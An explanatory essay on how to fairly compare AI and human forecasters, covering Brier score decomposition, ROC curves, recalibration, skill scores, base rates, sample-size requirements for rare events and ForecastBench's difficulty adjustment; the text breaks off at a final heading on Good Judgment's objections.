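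The forecaster controls calibration error and resolution, although even an excellent forecaster can't get much resolution on questions that nobody could predict. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when a tenth of them do. It cancels out when we compare forecasters who answered the same questions, but not when they answered different ones. This is one reason to use skill scores, which measure accuracy against a simple reference forecast.

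With the split, testers can see how the less accurate side could improve. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* reports that in the last quarter of 2024, the median forecast of ten Pro Forecasters beat the best bot across 96 questions. The lead was 8.9 points on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy, and it was not statistically significant. That figure alone doesn't show why the bot scored lower. Correcting the bot's probabilities could close much of the gap if they were badly calibrated, but would do little if the bot was worse at telling what would happen from what wouldn't.

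The split is exact only when the forecasts within each group are identical. Real forecasters give figures like 7%, 8% and 12%, so analysts usually group nearby forecasts, and the results then depend on where they set the boundaries. If they group only identical forecasts and no two are the same, each group holds one question and every forecaster gets the highest possible resolution. With a hundred or so questions, a claim that one side is "better calibrated" deserves some caution.

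### A perfect ranking with a poor score

Suppose half of the events in a large set happen. An AI gives a 40% probability to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't. An expert gives each event either 90% or 10%, and the outcome the expert rates more likely occurs nine times out of ten.

| Measure | AI | Expert | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50% | 90% | Expert |
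| Area under the ROC curve | 1.0 | 0.9 | AI |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.09 | Expert |
| of which calibration error | 0.225 | 0 | Expert |
| of which resolution | 0.25 | 0.16 | AI |
| of which uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | same |
| Logarithmic penalty | 0.64 | 0.33 | Expert |

The ROC curve is common in medicine and machine learning. To draw it, an analyst picks a probability threshold and counts every case above it as an alarm, then plots the share of events that counted as alarms against the share of non-events that did. Moving the threshold from high to low traces the curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with a tie counting as half. A forecaster who guesses at random gets 0.5.

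The AI scores 1.0 because it always gives the event a higher probability (40%) than the non-event (30%). The expert gives the event the higher probability 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and gives both the same probability 18% of the time. Ties count as half, so the expert scores 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

An AI can rank patients by risk better than an expert while giving less accurate probabilities. A hospital with 50 beds and 100 patients, half of whom will deteriorate, should prefer such an AI, because the hospital only needs to know which patients are at greater risk. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs an accurate probability, and should prefer the expert if the AI would tell somebody who is certain to deteriorate that the risk is 40%. Beating doctors on the area under the ROC curve shows only that an AI ranks patients better, so its probabilities could still be badly wrong.

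Counting wins can also give a different impression from averaging scores. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of its Pro Forecasters with a team of bots on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals' average lead was 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The average is the better guide to accuracy because a count gives narrow and wide wins equal weight.

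### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

The AI in the example has all the information a user could want but expresses it badly. Someone with a record of its past forecasts could see that "40%" means yes and "30%" means no, and could translate its new forecasts accordingly.

Platt scaling, which gave one language model its win over the Metaculus crowd, is a standard way to do this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) states the formula as

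corrected probability = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

The logit of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, higher probabilities become positive numbers and lower ones negative. The analyst multiplies the logit by a, adds b, and uses the function σ to turn the result back into a probability. The analyst chooses the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on past forecasts. For the imaginary AI, a = 20 and b = 12.5 would turn 40% into 99% and 30% into 1%.

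As long as a is positive, Platt scaling leaves the forecasts in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve and Murphy's resolution stay the same. Any gain comes from lower calibration error, so the correction can't add information the forecaster didn't have.

Recalibration can still improve scores enough to matter. When Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. In *AIA Forecaster*, which describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report that language models hedge. A model might give 60% when it should give 85%, or give 95% when the answer is already certain, to allow for something unexpected. They suspect that the hedging comes from training on human feedback.

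To correct this, they set b to zero and a to √3, a value from earlier theoretical work, which moves 60% to 67% and 90% to 98%. On one set of ForecastBench questions, this improved the score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting a and b to other questions from the same set gave 0.1071, while fitting them to a different benchmark gave a smaller improvement, to 0.1104.

But the same correction can also make forecasts worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the √3 stretch to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster instead improved the score to 0.1417. Presumably its forecasts were less underconfident to begin with, or too many were on the wrong side of 50%, where stretching always makes them worse. The imaginary AI has this second problem.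 Stretching with a = √3 and no shift lowers its 40% forecasts to 33%, although all those events happened, and its score worsens from 0.225 to 0.241.

So a correction has to suit the forecaster, and testers have to judge it on questions that weren't used to choose it. Keeping those questions separate can be difficult. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* left out one forecast at a time and fitted the formula to the rest, but the rest could include forecasts on the same question from other dates. The paper warns that this may make its results too optimistic.

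Correcting only one side's calibration error biases a comparison, because the other side's error still counts against it. An expert who picks the right side 90% of the time but only says 70% or 30% has a Brier score of 0.13, so a corrected AI with 0.10 beats her. The same correction would turn her 70% into 90% and her 30% into 10%, lowering her score to 0.09, and she would win.

Human panels probably do need some correction. An average of several people's forecasts tends to be too cautious even if none of the people are, since each of them knows only part of the evidence and the average doesn't add the parts together. FutureSearch (2024), in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, suggested a fair test of superhuman performance, which is whether the AI would still win if the human forecasts received the same processing. (FutureSearch acknowledged that its own business would suffer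 if simple AI systems could already forecast at that level.)

Alur and colleagues ran this test on their own system, which had scored 0.108 to the superforecasters' 0.111. They accepted that correcting the humans too was "arguably required", and tried a range of values of a on both sets of forecasts. The superforecasters did best with a = 1.72, almost exactly the √3 used for the AI, so they had been too cautious as well. The AI stayed ahead even when the superforecasters' forecasts were corrected with this value, which was chosen using the known outcomes. Correcting only the AI's forecasts therefore doesn't explain its lead, although the lead was still too small to be statistically significant.

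### The Brier Index

The Brier score is in squared units, so few people have a feel for how much a given difference matters. One 2024 paper treated an AI crowd and a human crowd as equally good if their scores were within 0.081 of each other, and FutureSearch objected that this margin sounds small but isn't. In early 2026 the superforecasters on ForecastBench scored 0.086 and the best AI systems 0.103, a gap of 0.017, which Kučinskas and colleagues equated to a little over a year of AI progress. The 0.081 margin is nearly five times that gap, so almost any two competent forecasters would count as equal under it.

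In March 2026, ForecastBench's organisers adopted a more readable scale as their main measure:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100, one who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 0. On this scale, the superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. A forecaster would score 70.6 by giving a probability of 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that didn't.

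A Brier Index of 70.6 does not mean that the superforecasters were right 70.6% of the time. A forecaster who gives a 51% probability to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side every time, but has a Brier Index of only 51.

The square root also changes the relative size of improvements. Going from 0.103 to 0.086 adds 2.7 points, while an equal improvement from 0.250 to 0.233 adds only 1.7. (This slightly moves the date at which a straight trend line would have AI catch up.)

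Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the Index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. They withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026, after readers pointed out the mistake. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant or adding a constant keeps it proper, but taking its square root may not.

The problem is easy to see with a single question. The square root undoes the squaring, so the Index becomes 100 × (1 − |f − o|), which again depends only on the absolute error. Somebody who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects an Index of 58 (70 if the event happens, 30 if it doesn't), but could expect 70 by claiming 100%.

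With many independent questions, luck has less effect on the average score, and the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears. If every event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% each time will give a Brier score near 0.21 and an Index near 54, while forecasting 100% will give scores near 0.30 and 45. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated that with only ten such questions, the best forecast is already very close to the true probability. ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds of questions from many fields, so the incentive to exaggerate there should be tiny. It could be much larger on a test where hundreds of questions depended on a few events.

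The correction did not change ForecastBench's ranking, because the organisers average the Brier scores first and then convert the average. If they had converted each question's score before averaging, the ranking would have used absolute error, and a system could have improved its rank by rounding all its forecasts to 0% or 100%.

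## How base rates can change the winner

A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score without knowing anything about the individual questions. Suppose 5% of the events in a large set happen, and somebody answers 5% every time. The squared error is 0.9025 on the events that happen and 0.0025 on those that don't, so the Brier score is

0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475

That is much better than the superforecasters' overall score on ForecastBench, but far more of their questions could have gone either way.

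### Skill scores

A skill score measures how much a forecaster improves on a simple reference forecast, such as the base rate (the share of cases in which the event happens):

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

Suppose an AI scores 0.046 on the questions above and an expert scores 0.042. Both scores look very good, and they differ by only 0.004. But the AI's skill score is 1 − 0.046/0.0475, or 0.03, while the expert's is 0.12. The AI did barely better than someone who forecast 5% every time, and the expert's improvement over that baseline was nearly four times as large.

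The skill score can change who wins only when the two sides answer different questions, because on the same questions it divides both scores by the same number. Suppose a second expert scores 0.15 on questions where 30% of the events happen. Always saying 30% would score 0.21 there, so this expert has a skill score of 0.29, far above the AI's, even though the expert's raw score is more than three times as high.

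*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of late 2025 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The answer was yes for 40% of the questions, so always forecasting a 40% chance of yes would have earned a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, scoring 0.227, for a skill score of 0.057. GPT-5.2 scored 0.433, for a skill score of −0.80.

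The negative scores are probably too low. Nel asked each model for a yes or no, and then for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions. If those figures had been its real probabilities of "yes", it would have answered "yes" nearly every time and been right about 40% of the time, but its actual answers were right 65% of the time. It seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". Claude's forecasts don't show this pattern, so its small positive score is easier to believe.

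Skill scores are also unreliable when there are few questions. With 20 questions and a true base rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens. If none does, and the testers use the observed base rate as the reference forecast, that forecast is zero for every question and therefore perfect, so the skill score formula divides by zero. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus, cites earlier work showing that skill scores are biased in small samples, and instead uses the difference between the forecaster's score and the reference's score. Its reference is the market price, which is usually much harder to beat than a base rate.

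### When the cases become rarer

The base rate can also reverse a ranking. In medicine, the base rate of a disease is its prevalence. Testers usually report a diagnostician's sensitivity, which is the share of ill people the diagnostician calls ill, and specificity, which is the share of healthy people called healthy.

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, while an expert has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The AI misses fewer ill people and the expert raises fewer false alarms. With prevalence π, the overall share of correct answers is

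accuracy = sensitivity × π + specificity × (1 − π)

The AI's accuracy is 0.90 whatever the prevalence. The expert's is 0.80π + 0.97(1 − π), which simplifies to 0.97 − 0.17π. If half the patients are ill, the AI wins by 0.900 to 0.885. If 1% are ill, the expert wins by 0.968 to 0.900. The two are equal when

0.97 − 0.17π = 0.90, so π = 0.07/0.17 ≈ 41%

A research team that collects equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, which is a convenient design for a diagnostic study, would find the AI more accurate than the expert. A clinic that used the same AI to screen the public would find the expert more accurate, even though neither had become better or worse at the job.

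Accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, though, and hardly anyone would. Suppose a missed case is c times as bad as a false alarm. The AI misses 10% of ill people and the expert 20%, while the AI raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people and the expert for 3%. The AI does less harm overall if

0.10cπ + 0.10(1 − π) < 0.20cπ + 0.03(1 − π)

which rearranges to

π/(1 − π) > 0.7/c

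| How many false alarms a missed case is worth | The AI is better when prevalence is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 6.5% |
| 20 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

If 100 people in a group of 10,000 are ill, the AI misses 10 of them and raises 990 false alarms, while the expert misses 20 and raises 297. The AI therefore catches 10 more cases but raises 693 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a case is more than about 69 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

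A third option is to call everybody healthy. This makes only 100 mistakes, so its accuracy of 0.99 beats both the AI and the expert. Once a missed case is considered as bad as about four false alarms, the expert becomes the best choice. Above 69 false alarms, the AI is best, until missed cases count for so much that the clinic should simply treat everyone as ill. Which is the better screener for this disease therefore depends on how bad we judge each kind of mistake to be, which is a choice about values.

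The reversal assumes that the AI keeps the same alarm threshold. Many systems produce a probability, and the clinic can choose the cut-off. If a stricter cut-off gave the AI a specificity of 0.97 and it still caught 82% of ill people, it would beat the expert at every prevalence and with every weighting. Testers should therefore check whether the AI can match the expert's specificity and still catch more cases before they conclude that the winner depends on prevalence.

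### The mix of questions

Forecasting tests have a similar problem because most combine several kinds of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compared xAI's Grok 4.20 on ForecastBench with a baseline that used no language model. The baseline repeated the market price on market questions and gave the historical base rate on dataset questions. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, Grok scored 4.7 points above the baseline on dataset questions and 1.9 points below it on market questions, even though it had also seen the market prices.

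If dataset questions have a weight of w, Grok's overall lead is

4.7w − 1.9(1 − w)

Equal weights, which ForecastBench uses, put Grok 1.4 points ahead. If only a fifth of the weight goes to dataset questions, it is 0.6 points behind. The switch comes at w = 1.9/6.6, or about 29%. A bank that mostly asks about interest rates and a foreign ministry that mostly asks about coups could look at the same results and reasonably choose differently. (Only the lead on dataset questions was statistically significant, so it isn't certain that Grok was really worse than the market price.)

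Testers also change the mix when they discard questions. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) started with 412 forecasting tasks from March to June 2026 and kept the 130 that passed a screen for predictability. A specially trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 46.5 on those 130 but 25.9 on all 412, which put it behind GPT-5.6 and a simple momentum rule that expects recent price trends to continue. A trained model with 30 billion parameters fell from 54.2 to 35.2 but stayed in first place. It is reasonable to test forecasters where forecasting is possible, but the results on the 130 tasks would have given an investor who has to deal with all 412 too high an opinion of the smaller model.

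For *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) filtered about 10,000 questions from forecasting platforms down to 392, removing items like "Daily coinflip". They tested four models on 25 questions in each of six fields. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sport, where it would have done better by answering 50% every time.

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-5 understands geopolitics better than sport. But all four models got between 84% and 88% of the geopolitics questions right, and between 48% and 60% of the sports questions, so the geopolitics questions may just have been easier. Without a base rate for each field, or human forecasts on the same questions, there is no way to tell. (Some of the other scores also look wrong. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40, and a forecaster who is on the right side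 of 50% that often can't score worse than 0.34. Its confidence figures may have had the same problem as GPT-5.2's.)

### Which base rate?

So far we have taken the base rate as given. For most real questions, someone has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate the base rate, and more than one choice is usually sensible.

Suppose a prime minister has been in office for three years, has lost her majority and has just survived a vote of no confidence. How likely is she to leave office within 12 months? The figures in this example are invented, but the difficulty of answering is typical.

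| Reference class | Left within 12 months |
|---|---|
| All prime ministers of the country since 1950 | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Those without a majority | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Those who had just survived a vote of no confidence | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The last group resembles her situation most closely, but it has only four cases, so even if they were a fair sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The first group gives a steadier figure but includes many prime ministers who were never in trouble. Forecasters commonly start with a broad class, narrow it only by features they have reason to think matter, and stop before too few cases remain. They also have to ask whether the past still applies, since a change to the electoral system could make the older cases useless. Somebody forecasting the crossover faces the same choice when picking which earlier predictions about AI to learn from.

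The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) divides it into two problems. The first, metaphysical problem is what the event's true probability is if each class gives a different one. Hájek thinks this problem goes away once we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition, so that "35% given that she has no majority" and "20% given that she is prime minister" can both be true. The second, epistemological problem is which of these figures should guide a person's beliefs, and he concedes that it remains.

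*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because probabilities are predictions that people construct with a model. If a forecaster gives every case in a group the same probability and wants the forecasts to add up to the number of events that happen, that probability has to equal the group's base rate. Different groupings are then different models. Even if that is right, the forecaster still has to pick one. No single outcome can show which class was right for this prime minister, although scores over hundreds of questions can show which way of choosing classes works better.

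The choice matters for skill scores too, because a crude reference class can give an ordinary forecaster a high skill score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* lists the base rates for ForecastBench's types of dataset question. Questions about whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1% resolve as yes 1% of the time, and questions about swimming world records do so 99% of the time. In a test with equal numbers of each, the overall base rate is 50%, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows nothing about chess or swimming except those two base rates would score 0.0099, which gives a skill score of 0.96. The same forecaster's skill score is zero when measured against the base rate for each type of question.

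The better reference is quite hard to beat. On ForecastBench's dataset questions, forecasting the base rate for each question type scored 0.174. The paper's own system, which searches the web and analyses the data, scored 0.139, a skill score of about 0.20 relative to the base rates. Another AI system, Foresight-32B, did slightly worse than the base rates, though the difference was not statistically significant.

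### How well language models use base rates

People often neglect base rates. Many people told that the AI diagnostician above is right about 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy ones would say that somebody it flags is probably ill. At a prevalence of 1%, only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags are ill, or about 8%. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and other research in which both people and language models did better when given counts of cases instead of percentages.

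Newer models seem to do well when the problem supplies the base rate. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models used base rates quite accurately in their own reasoning. (In the same session, they judged a person incompetent and immoral for drawing the same kind of conclusion about men and women in different professions.)

Forecasters have to find the base rate themselves, and hold on to it when the news points the other way. Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without any news, the model gave this a 34% chance, reasoning that the index tended to fall back and had little time left to rise. After reading headlines about record highs, it raised its estimate to 54%, but the index did not end up above 6,050. This is one example, chosen to illustrate a failure, and news helped in other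 cases. It improved GPT-5's Brier score on politics from 0.21 to 0.18.

Telling a model to use base rates helps a little at best. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 ForecastBench questions. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, and asking the model to reason with frequencies improved it by 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning, the formal method of updating a base rate with new evidence, made the score significantly worse, by 0.030. It also produced the most extreme forecasts, so the models may have imitated the steps of a calculation and become overconfident.

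*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that giving its system the base rate for each type of question made almost no difference, because the system could find better data by searching. A system like this may already be using base rates without being told to.

After its autumn 2025 forecasting tournament, Metaculus surveyed the developers of the competing bots and received 39 replies, 29 of them from prize winners. Among the winners, bots that explicitly calculated base rates tended to score higher (correlation 0.38, p = 0.032). Six of the top 15 did so (40%), compared with about one in the bottom half (7%). These numbers are small, and Metaculus examined many other features of the bots at the same time, so one or two would probably correlate with score by chance.

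In the next survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best spring 2026 survey*, the correlation fell to 0.02 across 41 bots, and none of the 33 features tested had a significant effect after correction. Base rates may still help, since a sample of 41 could easily miss a true correlation of 0.3, and the spring figure covers winners and losers together. Metaculus also warns that only 48 of the 180 scored bots were in the survey, and that winners were far more likely to answer because they had to do so to collect their prizes. One developer quoted in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* still thought that good base rates, combined with market and community forecasts, had mattered more than clever prompting. On this evidence, using explicit base rates is not a good reason to expect a bot to beat an expert.

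### How many rare events are enough?

The most important forecasts are often about events with a probability of around 1%, such as a bank failure or a war. It takes a surprisingly large number of questions to find out who is better at forecasting them.

Suppose an expert gives each of many possible disasters a 1% chance, an AI gives each a 2% chance, and the expert is right. Call the true probability p and the AI's forecast f. On an average question, the AI's Brier score is worse than the expert's by (f − p)², which is only 0.0001. Luck has a far bigger effect. The difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of

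2(f − p)√(p(1 − p)) ≈ 0.002

which is 20 times the average difference. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average shrinks by a factor of √n. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the testers need the true difference to be about 2.8 times as large as this remaining noise. That gives

n = 2.8² × 4p(1 − p)/(f − p)² ≈ 3,100

Separating a 1% forecast from a 2% forecast therefore takes about 3,100 questions, of which about 31 will end in disaster. If the AI's forecast is 3% instead of 2%, about 780 questions are enough, because its error is twice as large. The logarithmic score needs more questions to separate 1% from 2%, nearly 4,000 by a similar calculation.

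A forecaster who can tell the riskier cases from the safer ones is harder still to detect. Suppose half of the disasters have a 1.5% chance of happening and half have a 0.5% chance. An AI that knows which is which would give one group three times the probability of the other, and an insurer would pay well for that information. But testers would need about 12,500 questions to show that the AI was better than an expert who gives every disaster a 1% chance.

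A gap of one percentage point is harder to detect for events with a 50% chance than for events with a 1% chance. At 50%, it would take about 78,000 questions. But few people care whether an event has a 50% or 51% chance, while a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the risk.

Metaculus's comparisons between professionals and bots have used about 100 questions each. If all 100 questions were about events with a 1% chance, there would be a 37% chance that none happened, and a forecaster who had said 0% to everything would then have a perfect score. Seeing no events would also be only weak evidence about whether the expert or the AI was right, since the chance of that result is 37% if the expert's 1% is right and 13% if the AI's 2% is right.

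Hospitals and insurers can avoid this problem because they have records of many thousands of cases. For wars and financial crises, testers can ask about more common events that tend to come first, such as border clashes or credit downgrades. But a forecaster who predicts clashes well may not be good at telling which of them will lead to war. Testers also can't solve the problem just by writing more questions about the same danger. Three thousand questions about individual banks would reach the required number, but if most of the failures came from a single crisis, the test would mainly show who had predicted that crisis.

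## Comparing an AI with humans who answered different questions

ForecastBench ranks superforecasters beside the newest AI systems, but the two groups have answered none of the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems that have since caught up with them answered later questions. ForecastBench uses a formula to make the two sets of scores comparable, so the claim that AI has matched the best human forecasters depends partly on whether that formula works.

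### The benchmark and its one human round

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates 250 of them from templates and data series, such as share prices, inflation rates and counts of riots. One from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later. The other 250 come from four forecasting platforms (Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). One of these was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

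*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the only round so far in which superforecasters took part. The testers drew 200 questions from the AI systems' set and gave 20 to each of 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. The public had an hour to answer, while the superforecasters had nine days. The superforecasters worked alone until about halfway through, when the testers let them see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions, and answer extra ones.

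The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The two human rows are medians of the group's forecasts.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

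Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best AI in the round. It did about as well as the public overall, but the superforecasters beat it by a margin much too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). Everyone answered the same questions by the same deadline, so the testers did not have to adjust anything. Many market questions had not resolved yet, so the testers scored forecasts on those questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. This is a weakness because it rewards agreeing with the crowd.

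The AI systems also had to forecast combinations of two events, such as a recession and a record high on the stock market. The testers never asked the humans about these combinations, but estimated their answers by treating the two events as independent. This put the humans at a disadvantage, because people can see that a recession makes a record high less likely. Even so, the humans won by a wider margin when combinations were included, with the superforecasters scoring 0.076 and the best AI 0.130 (lower is better).

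### How the difficulty adjustment works

The direct comparison ended there, because new AI models answered new questions while the superforecasters' answers stayed the same. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* reports that the institute confirmed to Good Judgment that the newer systems share no questions with the superforecasters. Their raw Brier scores therefore cannot be usefully compared.

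ForecastBench therefore corrects each score for the difficulty of the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives the formula as

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

The average difficulty is the same for everyone on a given day, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It only returns the figures to a familiar scale. Estimating each question's difficulty is the hard part, and ForecastBench does this differently for its two types of question.

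For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score, which is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. In the invented example below, a superforecaster and an AI each forecast a different event, and both events happen. The average difficulty is 0.08.

| | Forecast | Brier score | Market price | Difficulty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | 70% | 0.0900 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.0100 |
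| AI | 92% | 0.0064 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0764 |

The AI has a much better raw score, but most people expected the event it forecast. The superforecaster improved on the market by 0.07 and the AI by less than 0.004, so the superforecaster scores better after the adjustment.

This adjustment is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. If prediction markets became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, perhaps because AI systems had started trading on them, beating the market by 0.02 would take more skill in 2026 than in 2024, and the adjustment would be unfair to the newer AI systems. If the newer questions came from markets with fewer traders, which may be easier to beat, the adjustment would favour those systems.

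The adjustment also doesn't completely remove the effect of difficulty. In the example, the AI could have beaten the market by at most 0.01, even with a forecast of 100%, while the superforecaster could have beaten it by up to 0.16. Forecasters have more room to beat the market, or lose to it, on questions where the market is unsure.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did, with a method called two-way fixed effects. The model treats each score as a sum:

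score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance

A computer then finds the effects that best fit all the scores at once. Forecasters who answered both old and new questions link the two sets of questions. A small invented example with average Brier scores shows how this works.

| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | did not answer |
| Older AI model | 0.16 | 0.20 |
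| New AI system | did not answer | 0.13 |

The superforecasters' raw score is 0.03 better than the new system's. But the older model scored 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 ones, so under this method, the 2026 questions count as 0.04 harder. The new system's estimated score on the 2024 questions is therefore 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, which is 0.01 better than the superforecasters' score, even though they and the system answered no questions in common.

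The method assumes that the older model was equally good in both years. That is doubtful, because a model without access to the news becomes more out of date as time passes after its training cutoff. This makes new questions look harder than they are, so the method adjusts new AI systems' scores too favourably. If half of the older model's decline came from out-of-date knowledge, the 2026 questions were only 0.02 harder. The new system's adjusted score would then be 0.11, and the superforecasters would win by 0.01.

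The institute guards against this by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Under this rule, no model can link 2024 directly to 2026, so one model has to link the superforecasters' questions to those of 2025, another has to link those to later questions, and so on. Errors in the same direction add up across these links. If three links each overstated the rise in difficulty by 0.005, the newest systems would gain an undeserved 0.015 on dataset questions, or 0.0075 overall, since dataset questions count for half.

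Some adjustment is still much better than none. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data and code, describes how the institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The simulations included cases in which the questions that were hard for the market differed from those that were hard for the forecasters. They are good evidence for the method in general, but can't show whether the real chain from 2024 to 2026 is off by 0.01, which is about the size of error that now matters.

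Testers could avoid the chain by giving the new systems the old questions, as Alur and colleagues did when they compared their system with the superforecasters on the 2024 set. But the answers were public by then, and a system that searches the web may find them.

### From a human lead to likely parity

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its first results with the new adjustment. The superforecasters had a score of 0.081 and the best AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. (The superforecasters had scored 0.096 in the 2024 paper. They had made no new forecasts, but more of their questions had resolved and the method of scoring had changed.)

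The institute called the gap of 0.020 modest. GPT-4, which OpenAI released two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131, so AI had improved by 0.030 in that time. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from there to a perfect score, and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. The superforecasters led on both types of question.

By May 2026, AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute on 16 July, concluded that they had probably caught up on the benchmark as a whole, about four months earlier than the institute had projected from its trend line. The top system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from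 several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. The institute said Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The institute tested whether the overall gaps between the superforecasters and the leading systems could be due to chance. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if Google DeepMind's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 14% of the time. All four values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute described the systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

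That does not establish parity, because the announcement doesn't specify how small a difference would count as parity, and the human results come from few questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and they determined half of the overall human score. The word "likely" in the institute's title is about right for Cassi but slightly too strong for the others.

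The case is stronger for dataset questions. Seventeen entries scored above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only those questions. Three Google DeepMind models had lost such a lead in the spring, but it would be odd for most of the 17 to lose theirs unless the human score they are all compared with is inaccurate. The institute expected many of them to stay ahead.

The institute listed its doubts in the same post. Its last superforecaster round was in 2024, the extrapolation from it becomes less reliable over time, and the ranking may change as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals also overlap substantially, which the institute thought fit parity better than an AI lead. Later coverage mostly left out these doubts. By October, The Straits Times had reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting models were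 already on a par with the best superforecasters. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gave ForecastBench as an example of AI equalling or beating top human performance.

### Good Judgment's objections

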